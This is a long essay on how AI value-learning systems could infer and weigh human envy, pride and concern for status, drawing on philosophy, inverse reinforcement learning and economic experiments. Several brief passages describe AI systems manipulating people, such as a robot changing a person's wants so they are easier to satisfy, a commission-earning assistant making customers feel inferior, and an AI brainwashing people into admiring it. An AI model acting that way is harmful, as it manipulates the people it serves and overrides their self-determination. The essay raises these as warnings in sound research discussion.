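Russell says in his notes that people usually envy visible things such as status and possessions, rather than well-being itself. This might help tell the two Alices apart. Suppose Alice gladly lends Robbie to Bob for an hour to treat his bad back, which nobody else can see, but refuses to lend it for an hour's work on his new car, which would please him just as much. This would suggest that she cares about him and envies the car. The test fails if she envies his good health too.

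The same remark shows that some envy contains an error. Alice sees Bob's car but not the long hours he worked to pay for it, so she may think he is better off than he is. She may then work just as hard to buy a car like his, and end up worse off. Robbie could correct that by telling her about the overtime. If she still minded the car afterwards, Russell's proposal would apply to the envy that remained.

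### Whether people need envy and pride

Russell's second doubt is that people may need pride and envy to keep up their self-esteem. He mainly has in mind their positive sides, which he identifies with self-respect and admiration for others. These are easy to protect in principle, because neither requires anyone to do badly. Alice can respect herself and admire Bob's cooking with E and P both at zero. The doubt is more serious if some people can keep their self-respect only by staying ahead of others or pulling them down.

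John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999), thinks the cause usually runs the other way, with envy arising from a lack of confidence in one's own worth combined with a feeling of being powerless to change anything. People who are sure of their worth don't want to drag others down, and they don't jealously guard their good fortune. His word for a better-off person's wish to keep others below them is "grudgingness", which is close to Russell's pride. If Rawls is right, hostile envy is a symptom of damaged self-respect, and ignoring it deprives people of nothing they need.

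Rawls generally considers envy a vice, but he calls it excusable when someone has so much less than others that it wounds their self-respect and nobody could reasonably expect them to feel differently. He accepts that satisfying such a person's rancour would make them better off. In Russell's terms, the wound reduces wA, so Robbie should count it even after setting E to zero. But then Robbie has a reason to make Bob worse off, because that would help Alice, and setting E to zero was meant to prevent this.

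Under Vallentyne's rule about suspect welfare, Robbie could count Alice's recovery as a reason to help her, but not as a reason to make Bob worse off. It could help her train for a better job and avoid mentioning Bob's bonus at dinner. Both actions fit Rawls's view that hostile envy breaks out when differences are conspicuous and people see no constructive way to improve their position. For whole societies, he would even reconsider his principles of justice if they caused a great deal of excusable envy.

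The entry on *Envy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for this account. Rawls expects envy to grow with the gap between people, but most observers since Aristotle have found that people envy those who are close to them and with whom they feel in competition. Narrowing the gap may therefore not reduce envy, and two people who share a house and a robot could easily envy each other over small differences.

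Lange and Protasi's *An interdisciplinary perspective on the value of envy* reviews psychological studies that distinguish benign envy, which moves people to improve themselves, from malicious envy, which moves them to harm the person they envy. The two are equally unpleasant, but benign envy is correlated with stable self-esteem and malicious envy with fragile self-esteem. This fits Rawls better than it fits the idea that hostile envy keeps self-esteem up, although the findings are only correlations and Lange and Protasi describe the evidence on what shapes the two kinds as partly mixed.

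People prone to benign envy also do better in school and sport, which would be a reason for Robbie to leave it alone. Some philosophers deny that it is envy. If Alice is really bothered by the difference between her and Bob, they argue, some part of her must want Bob to lose his advantage. Robbie can use the test behind this objection without settling what "envy" means. Suppose Alice envies Bob's fluent Spanish. If she would still want to learn Spanish after Bob forgot his, she wants the language itself, and that wish belongs with her own well-being. If she would lose interest, she was bothered by being behind Bob.

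### Envy that makes no mistake

A bolder defence holds that envy is often an accurate response to something that matters. In *The Things We Envy*, Sara Protasi argues, against Immanuel Kant, that much of what is good in human life depends on comparison. Kant thought envious people measure their well-being against other people's when they should look at what it is worth in itself. Protasi builds on Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who argue that even excellence is comparative, because how well others perform largely determines which achievements deserve pride.

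Protasi distinguishes two claims that have different implications for Robbie. The first is that people need comparison to judge how good something is. The standards for being a good father, for example, are stricter today than fifty years ago because other fathers now do more. This gives a father no reason to want other fathers to do badly, since his children would be no better off. The second claim is that many goods are positional, such as honours and, in part, degrees from selective universities. Alice can't have these goods unless others go without, so a robot that disregarded all comparison would leave out something she may reasonably want.

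Whether being behind is bad for Alice in itself depends on what well-being is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be bad on some theories that base well-being on what people actually care about, but not on most theories that base it on an objective list of goods. Robbie's designers have to take a side when they decide what belongs in wA.

Even if the defence succeeds, it shows only that envy needn't be an error. D'Arms and Jacobson say that morality may forbid people to act on fitting envy, or even to feel it. On their view, a robot could accept Alice's envy as accurate and still refuse to harm Bob to satisfy it.

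Protasi is more optimistic about envy, partly because people can learn from it. She imagines envying a sibling who has managed to forgive a narcissistic parent. She learns from her envy that she wants to be forgiving too, and from the sibling's years of therapy that she could be. Robbie could likewise use Alice's envy as evidence of what she wants for herself, while giving it no weight as a reason to hold Bob back. If its designers removed all envious behaviour from the data, Robbie would lose that evidence.

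Designers of a machine's own motives face a similar question about pride. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes giving a future AI something like the human desire for approval, because in people it leads to pride in being honest and helpful. The post would leave out the drive to enjoy an enemy's suffering. But it also traces status seeking to the desire for approval, and raises the concern that a very powerful AI might brainwash people into admiring it. If one drive produces both honesty and status seeking, Russell is right to be careful about removing pride entirely.

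Russell hopes that people who live with purely altruistic machines may become less proud and envious. He also warns that a machine could change people's preferences simply to make them easier to satisfy, and owners without envy would be easier to please. He tentatively suggests that machines should learn how people are willing to have their preferences changed. Alice might welcome losing her envy through travel or long reflection, but object if Robbie had quietly arranged it. *If We Succeed* (2022) still lists relative preferences and positional goods among the open research problems.

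## What a learner can infer from biased choices

Robbie could not tell an Alice who envied Bob but cared a lot about him from an Alice who cared less and envied less, even though it knew the formula by which her feelings became choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a learner that doesn't know how someone's wants become choices can find out nothing about those wants without further assumptions, however long it watches.

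### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner is given an accurate model of the world and the person's policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The learner can already predict everything the person will do, so watching them for longer would add no information.

The learner has to explain this policy, π, with a planner p and a reward function R. A planner takes in a reward function and produces a policy, so the pair fits if p(R) = π. Every reward function fits, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. That planner produces the same behaviour whether R rewards having money or penalises it.

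A robot that knows so little can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards. Whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function, compared with the best it could have done, is at least half the largest loss possible. The robot can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's choices.

Economists face a milder form of the problem. Even if people plan perfectly, several reward functions can produce the same choices, and those functions may predict different choices once the environment changes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. But this works only if the learner knows the planner. Otherwise, more environments won't help, because a planner can ignore the reward function in all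 of them.

### Five accounts of one salesman

Suppose Martin, a salesman, leases a larger car than anyone else in his office and usually refuses colleagues' offers to trade sales leads. The first three rows of the table apply splits that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The last two rows are closer to what his friends might say about him.

| Split | Reward function | Planner | What a robot serving that reward would do |
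|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the best option | Copy him exactly |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the worst option | Anything he wouldn't do |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces his habits regardless | Anything at all |
| Mistaken | Respect and income | Overrates what the car earns him and wrongly expects colleagues to steal clients | Find him better ways to earn respect, and show him that his colleagues are honest |
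| Sound | Being ahead of others and never being cheated | Plans well on accurate beliefs | Lease the car and guard the leads |

Nobody would accept the first three splits, though they fit everything he does. The perfectly rational split doesn't contain a taste for rank, only separate points for each act, such as one for leasing this car today and another for refusing that trade tomorrow.

People could seriously disagree about the last two, and behaviour alone doesn't settle that disagreement either. Suppose Martin sees records showing that his colleagues have never taken anyone's client, and he starts trading leads. The change suggests that he was mistaken, but someone could reply that he really wanted to keep his leads and the records wore him down, as a clever advertisement might. Calling the change a correction assumes that accurate records improve people's planning. Most of us would gladly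 assume this, but we haven't observed it in Martin.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a fitting planner and reward function can get the policy by running one on the other. This takes very little extra code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
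2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the three absurd splits from it with very little extra code. For the perfectly rational one, they need only a test that returns 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The absurd splits are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
4. A sensible split has to contain more. It must specify how far Martin overrates his car, and how far he overestimates the risk of theft, in every situation he might meet.

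The fourth step involves a lot of detail for real biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible split between values and errors must also specify the size of that difference.

The fourth step is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible split. But Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if we reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function, the new pair fits the choices equally well and its description is hardly any longer. A learner that prefers simpler explanations therefore can't distinguish a Martin who seeks respect from a Martin who wants to avoid it and always fails.

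These results depend on a programming language in which such basic operations are short, and one could rig a language to favour the sensible answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time, or requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex, but they expect similar absurd splits to remain in either case.

### Learners with a short list of errors

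Evans and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the errors their learner considers to false beliefs and a bias toward immediate rewards.

To test whether this list was reasonable, they asked people to explain the diners' walks in their own words, without any background about the diners. Thirty-one people explained a walk like Alice's and 40 explained one like Beth's. Few explanations fell outside the learner's categories, and for both walks the three categories people used most were the three the learner scored highest. People and the learner both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if she likes the café slightly more than donuts, because she would have resisted if she liked it much more and wouldn't have set out for it if she liked it less.

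In another experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches from which the learner had inferred, with a probability of 0.59, that the diner preferred the café. Fifty-four percent of them agreed, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this was not clearly a majority.

Agreement between the learner and human observers can't show that either is right about the diner, who exists only on a grid. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a standard other than human judgement. Their method could treat distrust as a belief to estimate, just as it can estimate whether Beth believed the noodle shop was open. But the diners have no rivals and nobody cheats them, so the experiments don't test how well the method would handle concern for rank or distrust.

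*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same approach to language models that play repeated games. It estimates a model's preferences together with how far ahead it plans, how often it repeats itself and how often it makes mistakes. The calculation assumes a policy for the other player. If a model plays cautiously because it predicts a betrayal that this policy doesn't include, the method may wrongly attribute that caution to a preference.

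### Learning the errors from data

Evans and colleagues specified the biases in their model by hand. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this approach with learning a model of human behaviour from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried learning the biases because a hand-written list can contain the wrong ones. They imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A learner that models only short-sightedness might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can do it again.

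Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner. Their demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, were open to temptation, or judged their chance of slipping too low or too high. Half of the agents also chose with some randomness.

The researchers had to add assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. They assumed throughout that an agent plans the same way on similar grids. In one version, the network also saw the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, it saw no rewards but started out imitating a perfect planner, on the assumption that the agents were close to rational. The table gives the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

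| Method | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, near-rational start | 86.4% |
| Assume that agents are rational but noisy | 79.7% |
| Assume that agents are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the proof. With neither assumption, the network learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted but predicted their actions very well. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72 percent of a perfectly rational agent's moves, more than any other method. So a company that chose a value learner by how well it predicted customers' behavior would have picked this one.

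The learned planners were also imprecise. When the agent was perfectly rational, they recovered less than 90 percent of the reward, while exact planning recovered 98 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of the learned planners' flexibility. But exact planning recovered only 9 percent when it modeled a noisy agent as noise-free.

They call the assumption that a person plans in a similar way across tasks very strong, because people may have different biases in different areas of life. For example, Martin could be guarded about his leads but careless about lending his car.

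### Errors that help the learner

A bias can make it easier to infer what people want if the learner knows about the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems and measured how much probability a Bayesian learner gave to the true reward function. Seven of the eight, when set to the strength that helped the learner most, let it infer more than it could from perfectly rational behaviour.

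In their driving example, a rational driver merges between two cars whether or not she likes speed, so her merging doesn't reveal whether she likes it. A short-sighted driver merges if she doesn't care about speed but tries to overtake if she does. When the learner was considering four possible reward functions, watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed half of its uncertainty, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none.

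Excessive suspicion could help in the same way. Suppose a homeowner pays a builder $1,000 in advance, although he thinks only 60 percent of builders do the work. If he weighs gains and losses equally, he must stand to gain at least $667 if the builder does the work. The same payment from a neighbour who thinks 95 percent of builders do the work would show only that he stood to gain at least $53. But the learner can't tell from the payment what each man believes, and would have to know that already.

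A learner that treated people's biases as random noise could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. Knowing roughly how people were biased helped a lot. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. These results come from simulations, and Chan and colleagues say that benefiting from people's irrationality would require precise models of it.

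### When the model of the person is wrong

Some kinds of error in a model of human choice matter more than others. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

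A learner can infer a concern for status that a person doesn't have if it is wrong about which options were available to them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of someone who picks a product in flashy packaging because they have no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that thinks they compared the two will infer that they value flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot that is wrong about the available options learns the opposite of what the person wants.

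Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, finds a related problem in the comparisons that train chatbots. People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good or because the difference is hard to notice. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing an option (the logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) are

ℓ = η + β · Δ

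Here Δ is how much better the option would seem after full deliberation, and β is how much attention the person gives to the difference. The default η covers influences such as habit and the order of the options.

The formula also fits guarded people. Suppose Martin accepts 27 percent of his colleagues' offers to trade leads, which is a log odds of −1. With β at 1, at least three explanations fit:

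- He dislikes trading leads (η = 0, Δ = −1).
- He has no view on it and tends to refuse by reflex (η = −1, Δ = 0).
- He would like to trade if he thought about it, but has a stronger reflex to refuse (η = −2, Δ = 1).

More offers of the same kind can't separate these explanations, because only the total affects what he does. Xing suggests measuring other things too, such as how long people take to answer.

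Uneven attention can even lead a learner to rank the wrong option first. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60 percent of the time and A over C 60 percent of the time. They choose B over C 88 percent of the time, because C's faults are easier to see next to B. People favour the better option in every pair, yet the standard method for training chatbots would rank B above A.

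Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. About 4.2 percent of the variation was circular, meaning that giving each model a single score could not account for it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5 percent. Uneven attention would explain the excess, but so would pooling votes from different people on different questions.

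Horter and colleagues show that a learner can improve even when most of its training comparisons are biased, if it recognises the bias. Their method lowers β for comparisons that look biased. They trained a language model on comparisons in which the biased answer won three times out of four. Before training, the model gave the right answer 42 percent of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced this to less than 2 percent, while adjusting β raised it to 68 percent. The gains depended on how well the second model identified bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for each of the 21 biases that the second model identified best, and by no more than one point for the four where it was close to guessing.

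Horter and colleagues could measure this because their questions had right answers, and they used some of those answers to decide how sharply to lower β. We have no such answers for how large a car Martin should want. Horter and colleagues admit that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism, but they defend it in situations where long-running experiments have found that people choose less rationally. Such experiments might show that Martin misjudges his colleagues, but they could not show that he is wrong to want to be ahead of them.

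### Normative assumptions

What a learner can infer depends on what its designers assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares two assumptions about people who are still finding out what they like. If the designers assume only that people's choices become as good, on average, as the best single option, the machine can learn which option that is, but it can't reliably learn how much people value the others. If the designers assume that people follow the exponential rule, with estimates that approach the truth, the machine can learn both. Under the weaker assumption, it could learn that the large car is best for Martin, but not whether he would give up $10 or $10,000 a year to have it.

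Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption normative if it concerns the reward function or the planner, favours some ways of splitting behaviour into the two over others, and can't be deduced from observations. They compare the problem with Hume's argument that we can't work out what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Since the proof applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which designers could try to identify.

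The assumptions that researchers have used or discussed lead to different conclusions about Martin:

| Assumption | His concern for rank | His distrust |
|---|---|---|
| People choose what they want, apart from noise | A value | A value, unless the learner also models beliefs |
| People's beliefs are accurate | A value, or a means that works | Justified caution, or a dislike of trading |
| People plan alike across similar tasks | If he overrates cars, he overrates large offices too | If he misjudges colleagues, he misjudges builders too |
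| Errors are the biases that psychologists have catalogued | A value, unless a listed bias produced it | An error if, for example, he generalises from one bad colleague |
| Errors are what most observers would call irrational | Vanity or ambition, depending on the observers | Paranoia or prudence, depending on the observers |
| Apparent biases were sensible for our ancestors | Probably sound | Probably sound |

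The last assumption comes from attempts to explain biases as good uses of limited brainpower in the environment where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that it implies human goals are roughly what evolution selected for, which is certainly false.

Economists often also assume that they know the reward of one option in every situation. For example, they might set the value of refusing a trade at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is false, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. If Martin feels relieved whenever he refuses, a learner that sets refusal at zero will conclude that he dislikes the trades more than he does.

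Observers' judgements are the most natural guide, since people already use them, but they vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Martin's colleagues may also be quick to call his car vanity, because they look worse next to it.

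Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how someone reaches a decision. They imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls when her opponent bets confidently. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he will win. She acts the same way in both cases, though she wants opposite outcomes. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she relied on the cards or on her opponent's behaviour, but with a person we would first have to know what the signals in her brain mean.

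Russell warned that a learner may have a reason to change the person even after it has settled on a reward function. Suppose a robot can leave Martin alone, which is worth 10 by his present wants, or make him crave something easy to supply. Changing him is worth 9.5 by his present wants and 100 by the new ones. If the robot gives the new wants a 1 percent chance of being his real ones, changing him has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, so the robot will change him.

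If Martin plans badly, a robot that is certain what he wants can also do better by making his decisions for him. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that robots shouldn't blindly obey irrational people. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet account for self-determination.

### Wants about one's own beliefs

Armstrong has since pointed out that some wants don't fit the division into planner and reward function. A religious believer may want to keep believing and avoid sceptical arguments, while feeling sure that his god would protect him from doubt if he examined them. He will say no if we ask whether he wants to doubt his god, but he may well say yes if we ask whether he wants to know the truth.

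Armstrong thinks loyalty to a group is easier to handle. If a man distrusts outsiders because his friends do, he may mainly want to stay in their group. A learner could treat the distrust as a means to that end and help him keep his friends without it.

Cases are harder when the belief is part of what someone values. A woman may choose not to read her husband's messages because she wants to go on trusting him. Someone else may take pride in never being fooled and want to remain suspicious even of honest people. Martin may enjoy believing that he is the best salesman in the office when he is the third best. A learner that attributes all false beliefs to the planner will correct his and take away something he wanted to keep. If it attributes his belief to the reward function, it will have a reason to hide the sales figures from him.

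## People who give up income or pay money for higher rank

If we assume that people mostly know what they are choosing, we can learn more about a motive like Martin's by changing one part of the choice at a time. Economists have done this with surveys, credit cards, gym visits and a game in which players destroy each other's money.

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked 257 people at Harvard's School of Public Health which of two worlds they would rather live in. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. Prices were the same in both, so anyone who chose the first world gave up half of what they could buy to earn more than others. About half chose the first world.

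### What people say they would give up

Answers to a question like this can depend on which option people read first. Suppose 60 percent of people chose the higher rank when it came first and 40 percent when it came second, and the order only pulled people towards the option they read first. Then 40 percent would choose the higher rank in either order, 40 percent would choose the higher income in either order, and 20 percent would choose whichever came first. A learner should infer nothing from the answers of that last group, because they would depend only on the order. But it couldn't tell who belonged to the group. A third of the people who chose rank when it came first would have chosen income if they had read about that first.

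Solnick and Hemenway asked the same kind of question about other goods. Concern for rank was strongest for attractiveness and for praise from a supervisor, and weakest for holidays. People seem to want rank where it gets them something. If they simply liked to beat others, they would want longer holidays than their neighbours too. Being more attractive than others helps in finding a partner, and being praised more than others helps in getting promoted, but a holiday is just as restful if the neighbours have a longer one.

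The respondents' explanations support the same conclusion. They described rank mainly as a means to other things rather than a matter of envy. If they were right, a learner should help them get the promotion or the partner and needn't give weight to rank itself. Envy is embarrassing to admit, though, so these explanations are weaker evidence than the differences between goods.

Some respondents may also have had trouble imagining the second world, where everyone else earns twice as much as they do and yet a house by the sea costs the same as in the first. Anyone who doubted that prices would stay the same had a practical reason to choose the first world, because they expected richer people to outbid them.

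The question also let respondents be ahead only by choosing a world in which everyone else earned $25,000 instead of $200,000. A learner that took the answer as an instruction would make the whole population poorer, and the answer doesn't show whether the respondent wanted that, accepted it or never thought about it. Before deciding whether to discount the wish to be ahead, as Harsanyi would if it were hostile, the learner would have to ask about a case where people can move ahead without anyone else losing money.

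A single choice also gives little idea of how much someone cares about rank. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on

x − γ · x̄

where x is their own income, x̄ is the average income of others, and γ is the degree of positionality. At γ = 0 they don't compare themselves with others at all. At γ = 0.5, a $1,000 rise for everyone is worth as much to them as a $500 rise that nobody else gets. In thousands of dollars, the two worlds are equally good when 50 − 25γ = 100 − 200γ, which gives γ = 0.29. So people with γ at 0.3 and at 0.9 give the same answer.

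Later surveys used series of choices to narrow down γ. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) found in Costa Rica that cars and houses were more positional than holidays and insurance, but that people compared themselves with others to some extent on all four. In a representative Swedish sample, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found that income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure might not be positional at all. A learner that estimated one γ from someone's choice of car and used it to plan their holidays would probably overestimate how much they care about rank in holidays.

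### One set of benefits on two different cards

Answering hypothetical questions costs respondents no money. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) worked with an Indonesian bank whose customers had to spend real money. The bank normally required new customers to earn at least 500 million rupiah a year (about $35,500) for its platinum card, and only about 10 percent of its card customers qualified. The card also came with a higher credit limit, airport lounge access and discounts, so owning one didn't prove that a customer wanted status.

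To separate the two, the bank's callers offered gold card customers all the platinum benefits for an extra $26 a year. One group would get the benefits on a platinum card, and another on a new gold card that looked exactly like their old one. The callers told both groups that the bank had picked them at random, so that the offer wouldn't flatter anyone. Of those offered the platinum card, 21.0 percent accepted, compared with 13.7 percent of those offered the gold one. Bursztyn and colleagues put the value of the status at about $15.50 a year for the average customer, though they consider the figure only suggestive.

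In a follow-up survey of customers who had refused the gold version, only 1 percent doubted the bank's promise of equal benefits, so distrust probably doesn't explain most refusals. The sales script is a more serious problem. Callers told the platinum group that everybody would notice the new card, so the pitch may have created part of the demand.

The bank's records suggest that customers wanted people to see the card. Restaurants, bars and other social places accounted for about 18 percent of transactions among platinum customers with the lowest credit limits, but only 11 percent among gold customers with the highest. Online, where nobody sees the card, the two groups used it about equally. A survey found no significant difference in how often the two groups ate out, so platinum customers were apparently more likely to choose this card when the bill came. Many gave up money by doing so,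 because 48 percent of platinum customers also owned a card that offered cash back. Nobody assigned these cards at random, and people who enjoy showing off may have been more likely to get a platinum one, but that would also fit a desire to have the card seen.

A second experiment tested whether the platinum card loses value when more people can have it. The bank had lowered the card's income requirement to 300 million rupiah, and callers offered 93 existing platinum customers a "diamond" card with identical benefits for slightly more money. About 22 percent of those who heard only the offer wanted the new card, compared with 41 percent of those who also heard about the lower requirement. The platinum card's credit limits and discounts hadn't changed, but it no longer set its holders apart as clearly from people with less money. This loss is a positional externality, though the evidence for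 it is thin. With so few customers, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100, and callers also told the second group that banks now gave platinum cards to nearly anyone.

The experiments separate the desire for status from the desire for the card's other benefits, but they don't show whether people want status for itself or for what it brings them. A man who pays for dinner with a platinum card may enjoy looking rich, or he may hope that his guest will become a client. In the second case, a learner could serve him better by finding him clients, and he might then be happy to take the cash back.

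### When pride replaces the wish for status

Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether people want status less when they think better of themselves. Their first attempt, with 167 bank customers, was too small to give a precise answer. They then recruited 405 people online and asked half to describe an event that had made them proud and the other half to summarise the last film they had seen. Everyone then chose between a $500 gift card for Old Navy, an ordinary clothing chain, and gift cards of various values for Armani, knowing that they might win one of their choices.

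| Value of the Armani card | Chose Armani after describing a film | Chose Armani after describing a proud moment |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 15% | 7% |
| $500 | 30% | 22% |
| $600 | 52% | 45% |

The difference at $600 could easily be chance, but across all five amounts tested, the proud group wanted Armani less. This suggests that the admiration of others can substitute for self-respect, consistent with Rawls's view that people who are sure of their own worth care less about staying above others. Participants also ranked eight parts of life, such as family, work and financial success, by importance, and the exercise didn't change their rankings. So they may have had the same goals but needed Armani less to reach them.

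If that is right, these people wanted Armani as a substitute for other ways to feel that they were doing well, and a learner could offer them those other ways. Their taste for it was then neither a mistake nor quite an end in itself. But this explains only part of the demand, because at $500 about three quarters as many people still chose Armani after recalling something they were proud of.

Even this limited conclusion is uncertain, and Bursztyn and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The exercise raised scores on a standard self-esteem questionnaire only slightly, and it may have worked in some other way, such as by improving self-control. Armani clothes also differ from Old Navy's in quality. Among people who described a film, those with higher self-esteem were no less keen on Armani.

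The finding could also be abused. If people spend less on status when they feel proud, a shopping assistant that earns commission could make more money by making its customers feel inferior.

### What recognition is worth to those who get it

People usually try harder when they know others will see their results. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) examined whether people also like being seen, by asking members of a YMCA gym how much they would pay to have their attendance made public, or to keep it private, at different numbers of visits. Public recognition benefited members who went often and hurt those who seldom went.

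The researchers repeated the experiment with tasks in which people earned points for charity. Before starting, each participant answered 18 questions, one for each range of scores they might reach, about how much they would pay or accept to have others see that score. Fries (2023) reran the analysis of these versions in *Replication Report*. The table gives the value of recognition at three scores, calculated from the fitted curves he reproduced. A minus sign means that people would have paid to keep their score private.

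| Group | At 500 points | At 1,000 points | At 1,500 points | Average score in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | −$0.05 | $0.45 | $0.77 | 808 |
| Berkeley students | −$1.53 | $0.06 | $1.45 | 990 |
| Boston University students | −$3.47 | −$1.76 | $0.07 | 816 |

Recognition raised scores by 13 or 14 percent in all three groups. A learner that observed only effort would infer that recognition suited them all equally well. But an online participant with an average score would have paid about 30 cents for recognition. The Boston students were working to escape embarrassment, and one with an average score would have paid more than $2 to avoid recognition.

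An employer who used an AI system to motivate staff could easily make this mistake with a public leaderboard. The leaderboard would raise output, but nothing in the output would show the system that most people wanted the leaderboard removed.

Recognition is also partly positional, because people judge a score against what others achieve. If a gym published everyone's attendance and everyone came more often, the number of visits considered respectable would rise too. Some members would then go to extra classes just to avoid looking lazy.

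The online results are some of the better evidence that people value recognition for its own sake. Strangers on a website had little to gain from one another's good opinion but were still willing to pay a few dimes for it. The stakes were much higher in the Boston classroom, where people might meet again and a reputation could be useful. But the groups also differed in other ways, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much of the motive is practical.

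Fries found two small coding errors, which didn't change the main conclusions. After he corrected one of them, the order of the experiment's stages turned out to affect people's scores in two of the three groups. He also found that individuals differed a lot. Some valued recognition more as their score rose, while others stated the same value whatever they scored, so the curves behind the table are averages over people with different preferences.

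Prices like these may also be misleading because choosing can itself cause pride, guilt or anxiety. When it does, standard methods mismeasure welfare, as Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) point out in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*. Someone who rarely goes to the gym might refuse to pay to keep his attendance private because paying would feel like a confession, and it would then look as if he didn't mind being exposed. Bernheim and colleagues combine choices with people's reports of how they feel, which a learner could also do.

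### Paying to make others poorer

People can also raise their rank by reducing others' incomes. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) tested whether they would pay to do this. In the main experiment, 116 participants, mostly students, sat in groups of four behind screens and won or lost money by betting. Two players in each group received more to bet with and a gift afterwards because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. The favoured players ended up with about £11 on average and the others with about £6.

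Each player could then secretly delete the others' money, at a cost of between 2 and 25 pence for every pound deleted. Players could not gain any money by doing this, but 62.5 percent did it, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings.

The richest players lost the most, which fits envy. But if players had simply resented others for having more, the source of the money shouldn't have mattered. Players who had received no gift deleted gift money far more readily than money others had won by betting, seemingly to protest against an unfair advantage. The favoured players targeted betting winnings more than gifts, and Zizzo and Oswald suspect that they expected an attack and wanted to strike back. Zizzo and Oswald couldn't separate these motives cleanly, because nearly all the rich players had also received undeserved gifts.

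In a later version, described in *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo carried out the decisions of only one player, drawn at random after everyone had chosen, so a player whose decisions counted had nothing to fear from the others. Almost half the players still destroyed money, so fear can't have been the whole explanation.

Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, sorted 300 students by motive. Each student made three kinds of decision about whether to destroy half of a partner's money, at no cost:

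- without knowing what the partner would do, when both had the same amount;
- once for the case where the partner had chosen to destroy money and once for the case where the partner hadn't;
- when the partner had twice as much and could do nothing.

A spiteful person, who enjoys hurting or beating others, would destroy a partner's money every time. Someone who only dislikes unequal outcomes would destroy the money of a richer partner who had done nothing wrong, but someone who only retaliates would not. Among the students, 45 percent fitted the pattern for retaliation and another 45 percent never destroyed anything. Six percent fitted the pattern for disliking inequality, and five students, or 1.7 percent, fitted the one for spite.

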